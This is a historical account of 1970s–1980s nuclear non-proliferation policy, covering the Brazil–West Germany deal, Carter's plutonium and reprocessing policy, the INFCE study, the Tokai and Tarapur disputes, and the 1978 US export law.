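The Dutch foreign minister, Max van der Stoel, said his country did not want even an indirect part in the sale. His government first insisted that Brazil join the NPT, and argued that even under safeguards Brazil could use separated plutonium for a "crude explosive device". It also feared that American retaliation could delay the enrichment plant URENCO was planning at Almelo. Britain was easier to satisfy, although it shared some of the Dutch concern about where Brazil would keep its plutonium.

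The IAEA's statute allowed for international storage of surplus plutonium, but no such system existed. Brazil would accept a store on its territory only if Brazilian law fully governed it. The partners reached a compromise in late 1977, but a new Dutch government questioned it in early 1978. Schmidt declared that he would not let the Dutch parliament reduce West Germany to "a third-rate country". Later that year the three governments agreed that Brazil would store the plutonium at home under West German supervision. Britain and the Netherlands could visit the store on request, and Brazil needed West German consent to export reprocessed material.

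The Dutch obtained plutonium controls that Washington had sought in vain, so Hilfrich's conclusion that Dutch resistance only hardened Bonn's position seems too harsh. The Dutch succeeded because Brazil needed the fuel and they could withhold it. No one ever tested the arrangement, because Brazil did not obtain the complete fuel cycle the agreement had promised.

### What Brazil built, and what it hid

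Brazil ran short of money, and by the end of the 1970s the two governments had cut the programme back sharply. Angra 2, the first of the German reactors, did not start operating until 2000. When Bandarra reviewed the results in 2020, it was still the only power plant completed under the agreement. Angra 3, planned as its twin, remained unfinished, and the jet nozzle had not proved commercially viable.

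In 1978 Brazil's government, frustrated by the lack of a full fuel cycle, began a separate programme that foreign inspectors did not see, which became known as the parallel programme. The navy used it to develop centrifuges, which Britain and the Netherlands had refused to sell. When the programme was officially revealed in the late 1980s, critics in West Germany accused Brazil of misusing German technology.

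The agreement probably gave the parallel programme some help, but not its enrichment technology. Brazilian engineers trained in West Germany, and no safeguards agreement could stop them from applying general knowledge elsewhere. But the parallel programme had its own institutions and budget, and its centrifuges worked on a different principle from the West German nozzle process. The presumption of copying therefore did not extend to the navy's centrifuge plants. If Bonn had been free to sell centrifuges, Brazil would have received a far better route to weapons material, but any similar plant it built over the next 20 years would have been open to inspection.

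The deal's failure may have contributed more to Brazil's own nuclear work than its technology did. Brazil had turned to West Germany to escape dependence on the United States, and when the German deal also fell short, Brazil had a stronger reason to rely on its own engineers. It might have done so anyway, given its ambitions.

Brazil renounced its secret weapons programme after adopting a new constitution in 1988, Nuclear Engineering International reports, although the navy went on enriching uranium. An agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and a joint Argentine-Brazilian inspection agency brought full-scope safeguards into force on 4 March 1994, according to the IAEA. A protocol of 16 October 1998, listed in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 26 February 1976*, suspended the 1976 safeguards, presumably because the wider agreement had made them unnecessary.

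## Carter's plutonium policy and the fuel cycle evaluation, 1976–1980

When France and West Germany sold reprocessing plants in the mid-1970s, most governments with nuclear programmes expected plutonium to become an ordinary reactor fuel, so a buyer could say it was only preparing for that. American officials had shared this expectation and encouraged it abroad, but Presidents Ford and Carter abandoned it in 1976 and 1977. Carter then tried to convince other countries that they did not need separated plutonium either, first by example and then through an international study.

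### Why governments wanted plutonium

A light-water reactor, the most common type, gets most of its energy from uranium-235, so it uses less than 1 percent of the uranium mined for it. A breeder reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium and makes more plutonium than it burns. By repeatedly reprocessing a breeder's fuel, an operator could in principle get about 60 times as much energy from the same uranium. Planners in the early 1970s thought they would soon need breeders, because they expected nuclear power to grow so fast that cheap uranium would run short around the end of the century.

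The first breeders would need tonnes of plutonium to start, and only reprocessing could supply it. Until breeders were ready, utilities could recycle plutonium by mixing it with uranium and burning it in their existing reactors. According to Keeny's *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, it was conventional wisdom from the early days of the nuclear age that plutonium was the "indispensable key" to cheap nuclear power.

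The security problem grew with the plans. A breeder core with 4 tonnes of plutonium would contain 500 times the IAEA's significant quantity, and operators would regularly ship fresh fuel to it. Inspectors would have to account for a weapons material in everyday commercial use.

### Ford's statement

Reprocessing became an issue in the 1976 presidential election. *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (2002) recounts that Carter opposed it early in his campaign, partly to win over environmentalists, while assuring the industry that he was not against nuclear power. On 25 September he promised to stop the reprocessing plant under construction at Barnwell, South Carolina, until it was needed and safe, and then to let it run only under multinational control. According to an account published by PBS, few people noticed the speech.

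Ford's advisers had meanwhile told him that reprocessing was "useful but not crucial" for the next 10 to 20 years. In the same memorandum, which the State Department has published, they warned that opponents of nuclear power were exploiting uncertainty about reprocessing and waste, and that six more states would vote on anti-nuclear measures in November.

On 28 October, five days before the election, Ford (1976) announced in *Statement on Nuclear Policy* that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as "necessary and inevitable". Reprocessing would go ahead only if there was sound reason to think the world could control the risks. He asked all nations to avoid exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology for at least three years, and proposed that the IAEA store surplus civil plutonium.

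Ford offered binding letters of intent for American uranium to customers that gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and said Washington would negotiate over what to do with their spent fuel. But he admitted in the same statement that American enrichment plants still could not take new orders until Congress let the government expand them, so customers had little reason to rely on the letters.

### The Ford–Mitre study and Carter's decisions

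In March 1977 a group of American scientists, economists and former officials, chaired by Keeny, published *Nuclear Power: Issues and Choices*. It is usually called the Ford–Mitre study because the Ford Foundation paid for it and the Mitre Corporation, a research organisation, administered it. Joseph Nye had been a member of the group before he joined Carter's State Department. The group argued that forecasts of nuclear growth were too high and estimates of uranium too low, since rising prices would lead miners to find more. They also argued that recycling plutonium would save little or no money, and that breeders could be delayed for decades at little economic cost.

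A rough calculation shows why the price of uranium mattered. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt breeder costs $500 million more to build than a light-water reactor of the same size, and its owner pays 10 percent a year on that sum. The breeder must then save $50 million a year on fuel to break even. A light-water reactor needs about 180 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so, leaving aside the costs of enrichment and reprocessing, uranium would have to cost about $280 a kilogram. In the late 1970s the price was around $100. If uranium stayed plentiful, a country that built breeders early would pay more to use a more dangerous fuel.

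On 7 April 1977, Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing and recycling in the United States (Carter, 1977, *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*). Barnwell would get no federal money or encouragement for its completion as a reprocessing plant. Carter also put off the commercial use of breeders and moved research towards fuel cycles that gave no direct access to weapons material. The United States would continue its embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and would expand its enrichment capacity to guarantee fuel to other countries. The main domestic project to be cut was the Clinch River breeder, a demonstration reactor planned in Tennessee. Carter tried to cancel it, but Congress kept funding it throughout his presidency.

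Ford had made reprocessing depend on better controls. Carter added that a nuclear programme had no economic need for reprocessing, and this was the claim he most needed other countries to accept. State Department officials hoped that American restraint would help persuade them. In a paper summarised in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018), they argued that the domestic programme, "more than any other element", would signal American intentions abroad. The American example was weakened by a difference Carter acknowledged in his statement. The United States had plenty of coal, while many other countries saw nuclear power as their only way to depend less on foreign oil.

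### The allies reply

Japan imported nearly all its oil and had little uranium. Iwazo Kaneko, its minister for science and technology, told the American negotiator Gerard Smith in 1979 that it was "essential" to make the most of plutonium, especially in breeders. Japanese officials also felt misled. The State Department acknowledged in a 1980 paper, later published by the National Security Archive, that the United States had itself urged Japan to build its first reprocessing plant.

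Ryukichi Imai, an executive of a Japanese nuclear company who advised the foreign ministry, admitted that plutonium was not yet an economic fuel and that nobody needed to commercialise it soon. But he wanted Japan to keep learning how to extract and burn it, and he proposed limiting this work to the United States, the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan. American officials called the idea "frankly discriminatory", though they later accepted something close to it in practice.

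France and West Germany were more optimistic than Washington about breeders and less worried about plutonium. France was already building Superphénix, a commercial-size breeder, with German and Italian partners. Britain and France were also expanding their plants to reprocess foreign fuel, and their officials wanted to protect that business. Japan's contracts obliged it to pay 27 percent of the construction costs of the new European plants. Much of Japan's fuel was of American origin, and London and Paris feared that Washington would use its right of consent to stop Japan from shipping it.

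The European argument could still be right despite these commercial interests. Europeans accepted that plutonium was a proliferation risk and had helped restrict exports of plutonium technology. They thought advanced countries could manage the risk under safeguards, and that giving up breeders would leave them dependent on uranium suppliers, one of which had recently refused new contracts.

### The dispute over Tokai

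When Carter took office, Japan had almost finished a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai. A French contractor had designed the plant, which had cost about $200 million. It was to reprocess fuel made from American uranium, but the nuclear agreement between Japan and the United States required the two governments to determine jointly beforehand that safeguards would be effective there. The United States could therefore stop the plant from reprocessing that fuel, a power it had never had over the plants that France had sold to Pakistan and West Germany had sold to Brazil.

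Costello (2003), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, traces the dispute through declassified papers. At the start of February 1977, Vice-President Walter Mondale told Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda that reprocessing plants were "simply bomb factories". Later that month, according to The Japan Times' *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013), an American arms control official told a Japanese diplomat that, contrary to common belief, plutonium from ordinary power reactors could be used in weapons. Fukuda publicly called the issue one of "life and death" for Japan. In a July telegram, the new American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, warned that further delay would do severe and lasting damage, and Carter wrote on it that he would personally speed up a compromise.

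The negotiators first looked for a technical solution. American and Japanese experts spent two weeks in Japan assessing 14 ways to run the plant, with estimated costs from about $240 million to $2.2 billion. Some would have kept the plutonium mixed with uranium. France was proposing this method, called co-processing, for Pakistan's plant. Others would have left the product highly radioactive to make it hard to handle. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977), in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, reported that none of the options was a foolproof solution or a model for other countries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, pointed out that a country with the right equipment could separate the plutonium from the mixture, possibly within days.

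Smith and his colleagues offered Carter three choices:

1. Japan could run the plant as designed, with a limited amount of American fuel, as a trial site for better safeguards.
2. Japan could start the plant as designed but then carry out a major experiment in co-processing.
3. Japan could start the plant only after converting it to co-processing.

The third option fitted Carter's policy best, but it meant delay and might void the French contractor's guarantees. The Japanese would also have asked why Washington demanded something of them that it did not demand of Europeans. The US arms control agency still preferred a version of this option. It calculated that Japan could get enough plutonium for its next breeder from a British-supplied reactor, whose fuel Washington had no right to control. Since the breeder would have had its plutonium anyway, the main gain would have been to keep American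 fuel out of it.

Carter chose the second option, and Smith settled the details in Tokyo. *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan* reports that Japan received permission in September to process up to 99 tons of fuel over two years and store the plutonium. Japan put off building a plant to turn the plutonium into a form usable as fuel, although it had already paid $5 million of the $15 million price. It also postponed any major move towards a second, 1,500-ton reprocessing plant. But it could defer its decision on co-processing for the same two years. If each ton of fuel contained about 8 kilograms of plutonium, the agreement allowed Japan to separate nearly a hundred significant quantities.

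The negotiators tried to limit the damage by presenting Tokai as a special case. They argued that it was a finished pilot plant, run as an experiment, in a country that had joined the NPT. Smith and his colleagues had warned that Brazil, Pakistan or India might demand the same treatment. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him that Tokai was "bound to appear as an exception". The two governments extended the agreement several times, and by 1979 Japanese officials were stressing that the main plant would be difficult to convert to co-processing.

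Washington could legally veto reprocessing of the fuel, and Japan depended on the United States for its defence, but Carter gave way within eight months and let Japan reprocess. His officials judged that a breach with Japan would do more harm than the small amount of plutonium at stake. They were probably right, but the same reasoning would apply to any important ally. South Korea, whose agreements with Washington do not allow it to reprocess, still asks why Japan can.

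### An international study instead of a ban

At the suppliers' meeting in April 1977, the Americans presented a plan for what became the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE). According to the working paper that Stewart quotes, the evaluation would examine fuel supply and spent-fuel storage for existing reactors and then look for future reactors and fuel cycles that used "non-sensitive fuels". Carter won other Western leaders' backing, and told reporters that their public support for a study was significant because nuclear power was so politically divisive in almost every country. Unlike the suppliers' group, the evaluation would include countries that bought nuclear technology.

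Forty countries and four international organisations attended the launch of the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) in Washington on 19–21 October 1977, according to the IAEA's *INFCE summary volume* (1980). They agreed on a technical study rather than a negotiation, and no government would have to accept its results. France, West Germany and Japan could therefore take part without putting their plants at risk, but Washington gave up any chance that the study would bind them.

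Eight working groups did most of the research, with chairs from both supplier and buyer countries:

| Working group | Subject | Countries that provided the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplies of uranium and heavy water | Canada, Egypt, India |
| 2 | Enrichment | France, Iran, West Germany |
| 3 | Long-term assurances of supply | Australia, Philippines, Switzerland |
| 4 | Reprocessing and recycling | Britain, Japan |
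| 5 | Fast breeders | Belgium, Italy, Soviet Union |
| 6 | Storage of spent fuel | Argentina, Spain |
| 7 | Waste disposal | Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| 8 | Other reactors and fuel cycles | Romania, South Korea, United States |

Britain and Japan, two of the countries most committed to reprocessing, led the group that assessed it. The United States helped lead the search for alternatives.

The groups collected national forecasts and technical papers, and a coordinating committee combined their reports for a final conference in Vienna in February 1980. The IAEA counted 134 working group meetings and about 25,000 pages of reproduced reports. Donnelly (1980), of the Library of Congress, counted 61 meetings of 519 experts from 46 countries, so the two presumably defined a meeting differently.

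### What the experts found

The experts estimated that miners could recover about 5 million tonnes of uranium at reasonable cost. They expected enough uranium for the reactors then planned, but could not say whether mines would open fast enough to meet demand in the twenty-first century. Breeders would greatly reduce the need for uranium and suit countries with large nuclear programmes and little uranium of their own. Countries with only a few reactors had no strong reason to build breeders or reprocessing plants, because small plants cost much more per tonne of fuel.

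Participants did not agree with Washington that recycling in ordinary reactors was generally uneconomic, and held that the answer depended on each country's circumstances. They also found that a country could dispose of its waste safely whether or not it reprocessed its fuel, which removed one common argument for reprocessing.

The search for a safer fuel cycle failed. Keeping plutonium mixed with uranium, or leaving it radioactive, makes it harder for thieves to steal and use, but is less of an obstacle to a government that owns the plant and has chemists, shielded equipment and time. Other fuels have their own risks. A thorium fuel cycle, for example, produces uranium-233, which can also be used in weapons, and needs enriched uranium or plutonium to start it. Even a "once-through" cycle, in which nobody reprocesses the spent fuel, usually depends on enrichment plants and leaves plutonium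 in storage, where it becomes easier to recover as the radiation fades. A government that wants a bomb can also build a separate plant to make the material, whatever fuel its power stations use.

Multinational ownership looked more promising, since a host government would have to expel its partners before it could misuse a plant. But the experts could not settle where such plants should be, who would control them, or how to stop the host's staff from learning the technology. Talks at the IAEA on international plutonium storage ended in 1982 without agreement.

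No fuel cycle was free of risk, but some could still be riskier than others, and the participants declined to rank them. An American official complained in 1979 that Europeans were insisting on the "intellectually dishonest" conclusion that separated plutonium was not significantly more dangerous than spent fuel. His complaint had some basis, since the IAEA estimated that a state could make weapon components from separated plutonium within weeks but might need months if it started from spent fuel, even with a reprocessing plant ready. A parallel American study did rank the fuel cycles. An NRC summary for its commissioners quoted the study's conclusion that plutonium recycling was vulnerable to "a wide range of threats" and once-through cycles only to the most sophisticated ones.

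Diplomacy explains part of this refusal. Governments with reprocessing plants were unlikely to endorse a ranking that put their own fuel cycle last, and developing countries did not want a list of technologies that suppliers could then deny them. Some of the disagreement was substantive, because a ranking depends on whether one is more worried about theft or about governments building weapons, and on how far ahead one looks.

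Both sides could cite the evaluation in their favour. American officials pointed to its findings that breeders were a long way off and that small programmes did not need reprocessing. Europeans and Japanese could say that two years of study had given them no technical reason to stop. Hansard (1980) records that in February 1980 a British member of parliament asked whether the evaluation had vindicated Britain's stand on reprocessing, and the minister replied that the government would consider the findings. Austria's delegate told the UN General Assembly's *53rd Plenary Meeting* (1980) that the exercise had been useful because it brought suppliers and consumers together for a practical exchange of views.

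In Washington, Smith concluded that it was time to compromise and proposed giving Japan and Western Europe approval to reprocess for years at a time, instead of reviewing each shipment. Gerald Oplinger, of the National Security Council staff, objected that the planned plants would produce several hundred tons of surplus plutonium by 2000, far more than breeder research could use. He also thought Smith underrated American leverage, since Washington controlled more than half of the fuel that the new French and British plants could reprocess and nearly all of the fuel for Japan's. Carter lost the 1980 election before the argument was settled.

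### The forecast and what countries built

The case for breeders rested on how many reactors the world would build. The evaluation's forecasts for 2000 drew on national estimates and studies by international energy agencies, and covered only countries outside the communist bloc. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large reactor:

| | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA forecast of 1977, whole world | 200 gigawatts | 1,300 gigawatts |
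| Evaluation's forecast, non-communist countries | – | 850–1,200 gigawatts |
| Capacity in operation, whole world | 136 gigawatts | About 350 gigawatts |

The 1980 figure for operating capacity comes from a later IAEA survey. By 2000 the whole world had less than half the nuclear capacity that the evaluation's low forecast gave for the non-communist countries alone.

If each gigawatt of reactor capacity uses 180 tonnes of uranium a year, 1,000 gigawatts would use up 5 million tonnes in about 28 years. Planners who expected 1,000 gigawatts were right to worry about running out. At 350 gigawatts, the same uranium would last about 79 years, and miners have since found more.

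This outcome strongly supports Carter's economic argument. Keeny wrote in 1997 that events had "dramatically demonstrated the wisdom" of the 1977 policy. He was defending his own study's advice, but the record of breeders supports him. Japan's Monju breeder operated for only 250 days in more than 20 years before the government decided in 2016 to close it. By then Japan owned about 48 tons of separated plutonium with no clear use for it. As early as 1980, a Japanese institute had concluded that the country did not need a second reprocessing plant. In a paper released by the National Security Archive, a White House official called the institute's report the most impressive confirmation yet of Carter's premises.

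The low demand for nuclear power also weakens part of the American case. Carter's officials feared that dozens of countries would soon be trading plutonium as fuel, but high costs and slow growth in electricity use did much to prevent that, regardless of American policy. The forecast's failure does not fully refute Japan's argument about dependence. A country without its own energy sources might reasonably pay for insurance against a shortage that never comes, although Japan's insurance was expensive and hardly worked.

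### American policy after Carter

President Ronald Reagan lifted the deferral of commercial reprocessing in October 1981 but left private firms to pay for it, and none did. Barnwell's owners abandoned the plant in 1983. That year Congress also stopped funding Clinch River, whose estimated cost had risen from about $700 million to several billion. Reagan also gave Japan advance consent to reprocess American fuel, as Smith had proposed, under an agreement negotiated in 1987 and approved by Congress in 1988.

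No American ban on reprocessing remained after Reagan reversed Carter's policy, although *Tribute to Jimmy Carter* (Clements 2024), written for a campaign group, says the prohibition has held despite the reversal. Reprocessing cost more than storing spent fuel and buying fresh uranium, and later presidents differed on whether to support it. George W. Bush revived plans for commercial reprocessing in 2006, Barack Obama's administration dropped them in 2009, and Joe Biden's Energy Department paid for research.

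On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power, two of which favoured reprocessing. In one he gave the energy secretary 240 days to recommend a national policy on spent fuel, including an evaluation of reprocessing. He also told the Energy Department to stop diluting and burying most surplus weapons plutonium and instead offer it to companies as reactor fuel. In the other he directed the department to use its legal powers to approve privately funded reprocessing plants on sites it controls.

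In October 2025 the department invited companies to apply for the surplus plutonium. In January 2026 it asked states whether they would host nuclear "campuses" that could include reprocessing. The government had gone from discouraging civil use of plutonium to promoting it, but companies still had to show that they could reprocess fuel at a profit, which Barnwell's owners had been unable to do.

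## The 1978 US export law and the dispute over fuel for Tarapur

By early 1978 the United States had failed to persuade the suppliers' group to require full-scope safeguards, and the fuel cycle evaluation could not bind anyone. But Congress could still decide what American firms exported, and to whom. On 10 March 1978, a month after the IAEA published the London Guidelines, Carter signed the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*. The guidelines let a supplier sell to a country that kept some of its plants closed to inspectors. The Act gave such countries about two years to open them all or lose American supplies. Its hardest case was India, because a 30-year agreement made in 1963 committed the United States to provide all the enriched uranium for a power station at Tarapur, near Bombay.

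### How the Act decided on an export

A firm that wanted to export reactor fuel applied to the NRC for a licence. The State Department first told the NRC whether the government thought the export would harm American security, normally within 60 days. The NRC then checked six criteria:

1. IAEA safeguards cover the export, earlier American exports under the same agreement, and any nuclear material used in them or produced with them.
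2. The buyer will not use any of these for a nuclear explosive, or for research on one.
3. The buyer guards the material adequately.
4. The buyer will ask for American consent before passing the goods to another country.
5. The buyer will ask for American consent before reprocessing the fuel.
6. If the export includes sensitive technology, the same conditions apply to whatever the buyer makes with it.

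Most of these resembled the London Guidelines, but the fifth was stricter because it required something the guidelines only encouraged. The Act also defined sensitive technology more broadly, as any non-public information, written or not, that was important to building or running an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant.

A separate section added a requirement for full-scope safeguards. It applied to any export application filed after 10 September 1979, 18 months after the Act became law, and to any application under which the first export "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980, 24 months after the Act became law.

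If the NRC could not find that an application met the criteria, it had to explain why in public and send the case to the president. He could authorise the export by executive order if refusing it would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation aims or would otherwise endanger American security. Congress then had 60 days, not counting its longer recesses, to block the order by a resolution of both houses. The president could not veto the resolution, and Carter doubted that this was constitutional.

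The Act also cut off exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device, unless the president made a similar exception. This applied only to explosions after the Act took effect, so India's 1974 test did not count. Supplier countries could also lose American exports if they agreed to sell reprocessing technology that would come under the national control of a non-nuclear-weapon state. That rule covered only new agreements, so it did not apply to the French contract with Pakistan or the West German one with Brazil.

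### Existing agreements and the exception for Euratom

The law required Carter to start renegotiating existing US supply agreements with other countries. New agreements had to require full-scope safeguards and American approval of where the buyer stored its plutonium. The buyer also had to promise to keep safeguards on American goods for as long as it held them, even if the agreement ended. If the buyer exploded a nuclear device, the United States could demand the goods back.

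The Act left existing agreements in force while this went on. However, each shipment still needed a licence, so a customer with a valid agreement could still receive nothing.

The Act set a test for reprocessing known as "timely warning". Before approving the use of a new plant, American officials had to judge that it would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They had to give most weight to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. A plant that separates pure plutonium can hardly pass, since a state could turn its product into a weapon within weeks. But if a plant had reprocessed power-reactor fuel before the Act, officials only had to "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions, which helped Britain, France and Japan.

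The Act also made a concession to Western Europe. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) had an older agreement that gave Washington no general right of consent over reprocessing within the Community. Under the Act, a buyer that did not meet the fourth and fifth criteria could still receive exports for 30 days, and for another 23 months if it agreed to negotiate. After that, the president could extend the exemption a year at a time, but only for a "group of nations", which in practice meant Euratom. Presidents did so until the mid-1990s. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)* says the renegotiations took several years of painstaking work, which understates how long the Europeans held out.

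### Canada and Australia

Canada required full-scope safeguards before the United States did. It suspended nuclear cooperation with India days after the 1974 test and ended it in 1976. That December it announced it would make new sales only to non-nuclear-weapon states that had joined the NPT or accepted equivalent inspection. It also stopped uranium deliveries to the European Community and Japan for about a year, until they accepted stricter terms.

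Australia, which exported uranium but not reactors, announced its export policy in May 1977. It required non-nuclear-weapon buyers to belong to the NPT, so a country that opened all its plants to inspection but stayed outside the treaty would not qualify. Australia also wanted a right of consent over reprocessing, re-export and enrichment above 20 percent.

The Canadian and Australian governments could change these policies without asking a regulator or a legislature to rule on each shipment. The American system was more open because the NRC published the reasons for its decisions, but a customer had to satisfy three institutions that often disagreed.

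Canada's experience with India also suggested that a cut-off might not stop a project. Canadian engineers left a power reactor in Rajasthan unfinished, and India completed it without them. Tarapur's reactors, however, needed enriched uranium, which India could not yet make in the necessary amounts.

### The promise of 1963

The United States and India signed the Tarapur agreement on 8 August 1963. American firms would build two reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts, and the United States would lend India up to $80 million. The agreement was the first under a new American policy of guaranteeing foreign reactors a long-term fuel supply. Its text is in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a record of congressional hearings.

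The United States agreed to sell India "all requirements" of enriched uranium for the Tarapur station, up to a net total of 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. India agreed to buy it and to run the station "on no other special nuclear material" than American fuel and the plutonium made from it. This exclusivity mattered to India, which objected in principle to safeguards on equipment and accepted them at Tarapur on the grounds that the inspections followed from the American fuel.

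The agreement barred India from using the supplies for atomic weapons or "any other military purpose". It defined an atomic weapon by the device's principal purpose and did not mention peaceful nuclear explosives. It also did not require India to open any other plant to inspection. A 1971 trilateral agreement with the IAEA placed the station under the agency's safeguards.

### Four applications for fuel

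| Application filed | Uranium | NRC's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1977 | 7,638 kg | Tied 2–2, 20 April 1978 | Carter authorised the export, and the House declined to block it |
| Before March 1979 | 16,804 kg | Licensed, 23 March 1979 | – |
| November 1977 | 19,859 kg | Refused, 16 May 1980 | Carter authorised the export, and only the House voted to block it |
| August 1979 | 19,859 kg | Refused, 16 May 1980 | Same order and votes as the application above |

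The NRC voted on the first case six weeks after the Act became law. The commissioners tied, and Carter authorised the shipment on 27 April 1978. In his message to Congress, published in the American Presidency Project's *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, he argued that a refusal would "seriously undermine" his efforts to persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards. He wanted to use the two years the Act had allowed for such talks. The House rejected a resolution against the sale by 227 votes to 181, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Uranium Export to India* (1978). The league, which wanted the sale blocked, claimed that India would not let other nations inspect the Tarapur reactor. That was misleading, since the station was already under IAEA safeguards and the uninspected plants were elsewhere.

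The delays soon affected India. By mid-December 1978 the Hyderabad factory that made Tarapur's fuel had run out of enriched uranium, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing paper. The NRC approved another shipment in March 1979. Commissioner John Ahearne supported it because Indian Prime Minister Morarji Desai had turned away from nuclear weapons.

Two more applications were pending, each for about a year's fuel. According to the NRC, India's agent had filed the first in November 1977, 22 months before the cut-off for full-scope safeguards. The State Department recommended approval in March 1979. After Desai left office, the NRC asked in August what the change of government meant for India's nuclear policy. The State Department (1980) did not answer until 7 May 1980. By then the 24-month deadline had passed and Indira Gandhi, who had ordered the 1974 test, was prime minister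 again. She had not ruled out further "peaceful" explosions.

The dispute was now over the meaning of the words "would occur". The State Department argued that both applications were exempt, because India's agent had filed them before September 1979 and had reasonably expected the first shipments to leave before March 1980. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed. Its *Memorandum and Order* (1980) held that Congress had meant the rule to fall like a "guillotine" on a fixed date. On the State Department's reading, officials could leave an application undecided for years and the rule would still not apply.

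The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had good evidence for its view. In 1978 Joseph Nye, then at the State Department, had told Congress that American supply would continue only if a buyer had all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards within two years. The NRC's lawyers quoted this testimony in a commission opinion and concluded that the department had changed its position. But the State Department had the better argument about fairness, because India had not caused most of the delay.

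The commissioners refused both licences by four votes to none, and the absent fifth member said he would have agreed. They stressed that they were applying the statute and not advising the president. Carter overruled them on 19 June. He told Congress in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980) that a refusal might let India claim that the United States had broken the 1963 agreement and that India was therefore free to reprocess the used fuel. He also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He insisted that the applications fell within the grace period and that his order therefore set no precedent for an exception.

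Congress was much less willing to defer to Carter than in 1978. On 10 September the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 8 to 7 to block the sale, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate*, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee also opposed it. The full House passed a resolution against the sale on 18 September by 298 to 98, but the Senate rejected the same resolution on 24 September by 48 to 46. Congress would have blocked the sale if two of the 48 had changed sides. Carter had telephoned wavering senators from his aircraft, according to a newspaper report quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

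The vote settled only these two applications. Nobody could argue that a future application fell within the grace period, so India still had no dependable supplier. In 1983 Congress lost the power it had nearly used, when the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not overturn executive decisions by resolutions that were not subject to the president's veto.

### India's case and the American case

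India complained that the United States had changed a contract after India had built a power station around it. In 1963, before the NPT existed, Washington had known that India would have other nuclear plants and had not asked to inspect them. India had also agreed to use only American fuel, so it could not protect itself by signing up a second supplier. Another article of the agreement made equipment transfers subject to American laws and licences. The article on fuel contained no such wording, although it left delivery terms to a later contract.

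Indians also saw a double standard. The Indian editorial *US blackmail*, from the Girilal Jain Archive, accused the United States of repudiating its obligation before the full-scope rule had come into force. It pointed out that Euratom's members, led by France, had refused to open new negotiations by the Act's deadline of 9 April 1978, yet Washington had approved 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium for several of them.

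The comparison was only partly fair. Euratom's exemption concerned American consent to reprocessing and re-export, whereas India's dispute was over inspection. The Community's non-nuclear-weapon members had already accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. But the Europeans did get time that India did not, because they were important allies and customers.

The United States was concerned first about India's other plants, because inspectors could account for all of Tarapur's uranium without detecting a bomb programme in a nearby laboratory. It also argued that supplying Tarapur let India save its own uranium, money and engineers for uninspected work. Supplying the station also gave India civil nuclear trade without the duties of NPT membership, so other countries had less reason to join the treaty.

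Supporters of the Act could add that India had changed the bargain first with its 1974 nuclear test, and that its promise of peaceful use no longer gave Americans the protection they thought they had. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, warned in a separate opinion in 1980 that if India escaped full-scope safeguards, "other countries will be quick to seek similar exemptions".

India had the stronger case on the contract, because it had not diverted fuel from Tarapur and a new domestic law does not normally release a government from an international agreement. But exempting old contracts would have excused the country whose nuclear test had led to the law, so the United States had the stronger case on policy. Congress could have openly written such an exemption and accepted the consequences. Instead, it kept the 1963 agreement in force but made it almost impossible for the United States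 to supply the fuel it had promised.

### The used fuel and the French solution

By 1980 India held about 200 tons of used American fuel. Gilinsky wrote that India could separate more than a ton of plutonium from it, over 125 of the IAEA's significant quantities. He described the fuel as a hostage, because India had said it would consider itself free to reprocess the fuel as it saw fit if deliveries stopped.

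The 1963 agreement allowed reprocessing in India after a "joint determination" that safeguards could work effectively at the plant. When the Atomic Energy Commission submitted the agreement to President Kennedy, it noted that India planned to build its own plant and that the agreement would permit reprocessing there. India could therefore treat American consent as a technical question about inspection. The 1978 Act made consent depend on a broader judgement about proliferation, a condition India had never agreed to.

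American officials had seen the danger early. Their files included a paper on "potential assertions of breach by India", mentioned in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission letter answering a records request of December 1978. If Washington stopped supplying fuel, it might lose its controls over the plutonium, but if it continued, India could repeat the threat to obtain more fuel, and so more plutonium. Taking the used fuel back to the United States would have avoided both problems, but the Act let Congress block any such commitment except for limited quantities in an emergency.

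In 1982 Ronald Reagan's administration got around the fuel problem by agreeing with India that France would supply Tarapur instead of the United States, with the station still under IAEA safeguards. India needed American consent because the 1963 agreement barred it from using other fuel at the station. France could supply the fuel because it still refused to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. That refusal had frustrated American negotiators, but it now allowed Tarapur to be supplied despite the restrictions in US law. The sale was consistent with the London Guidelines.

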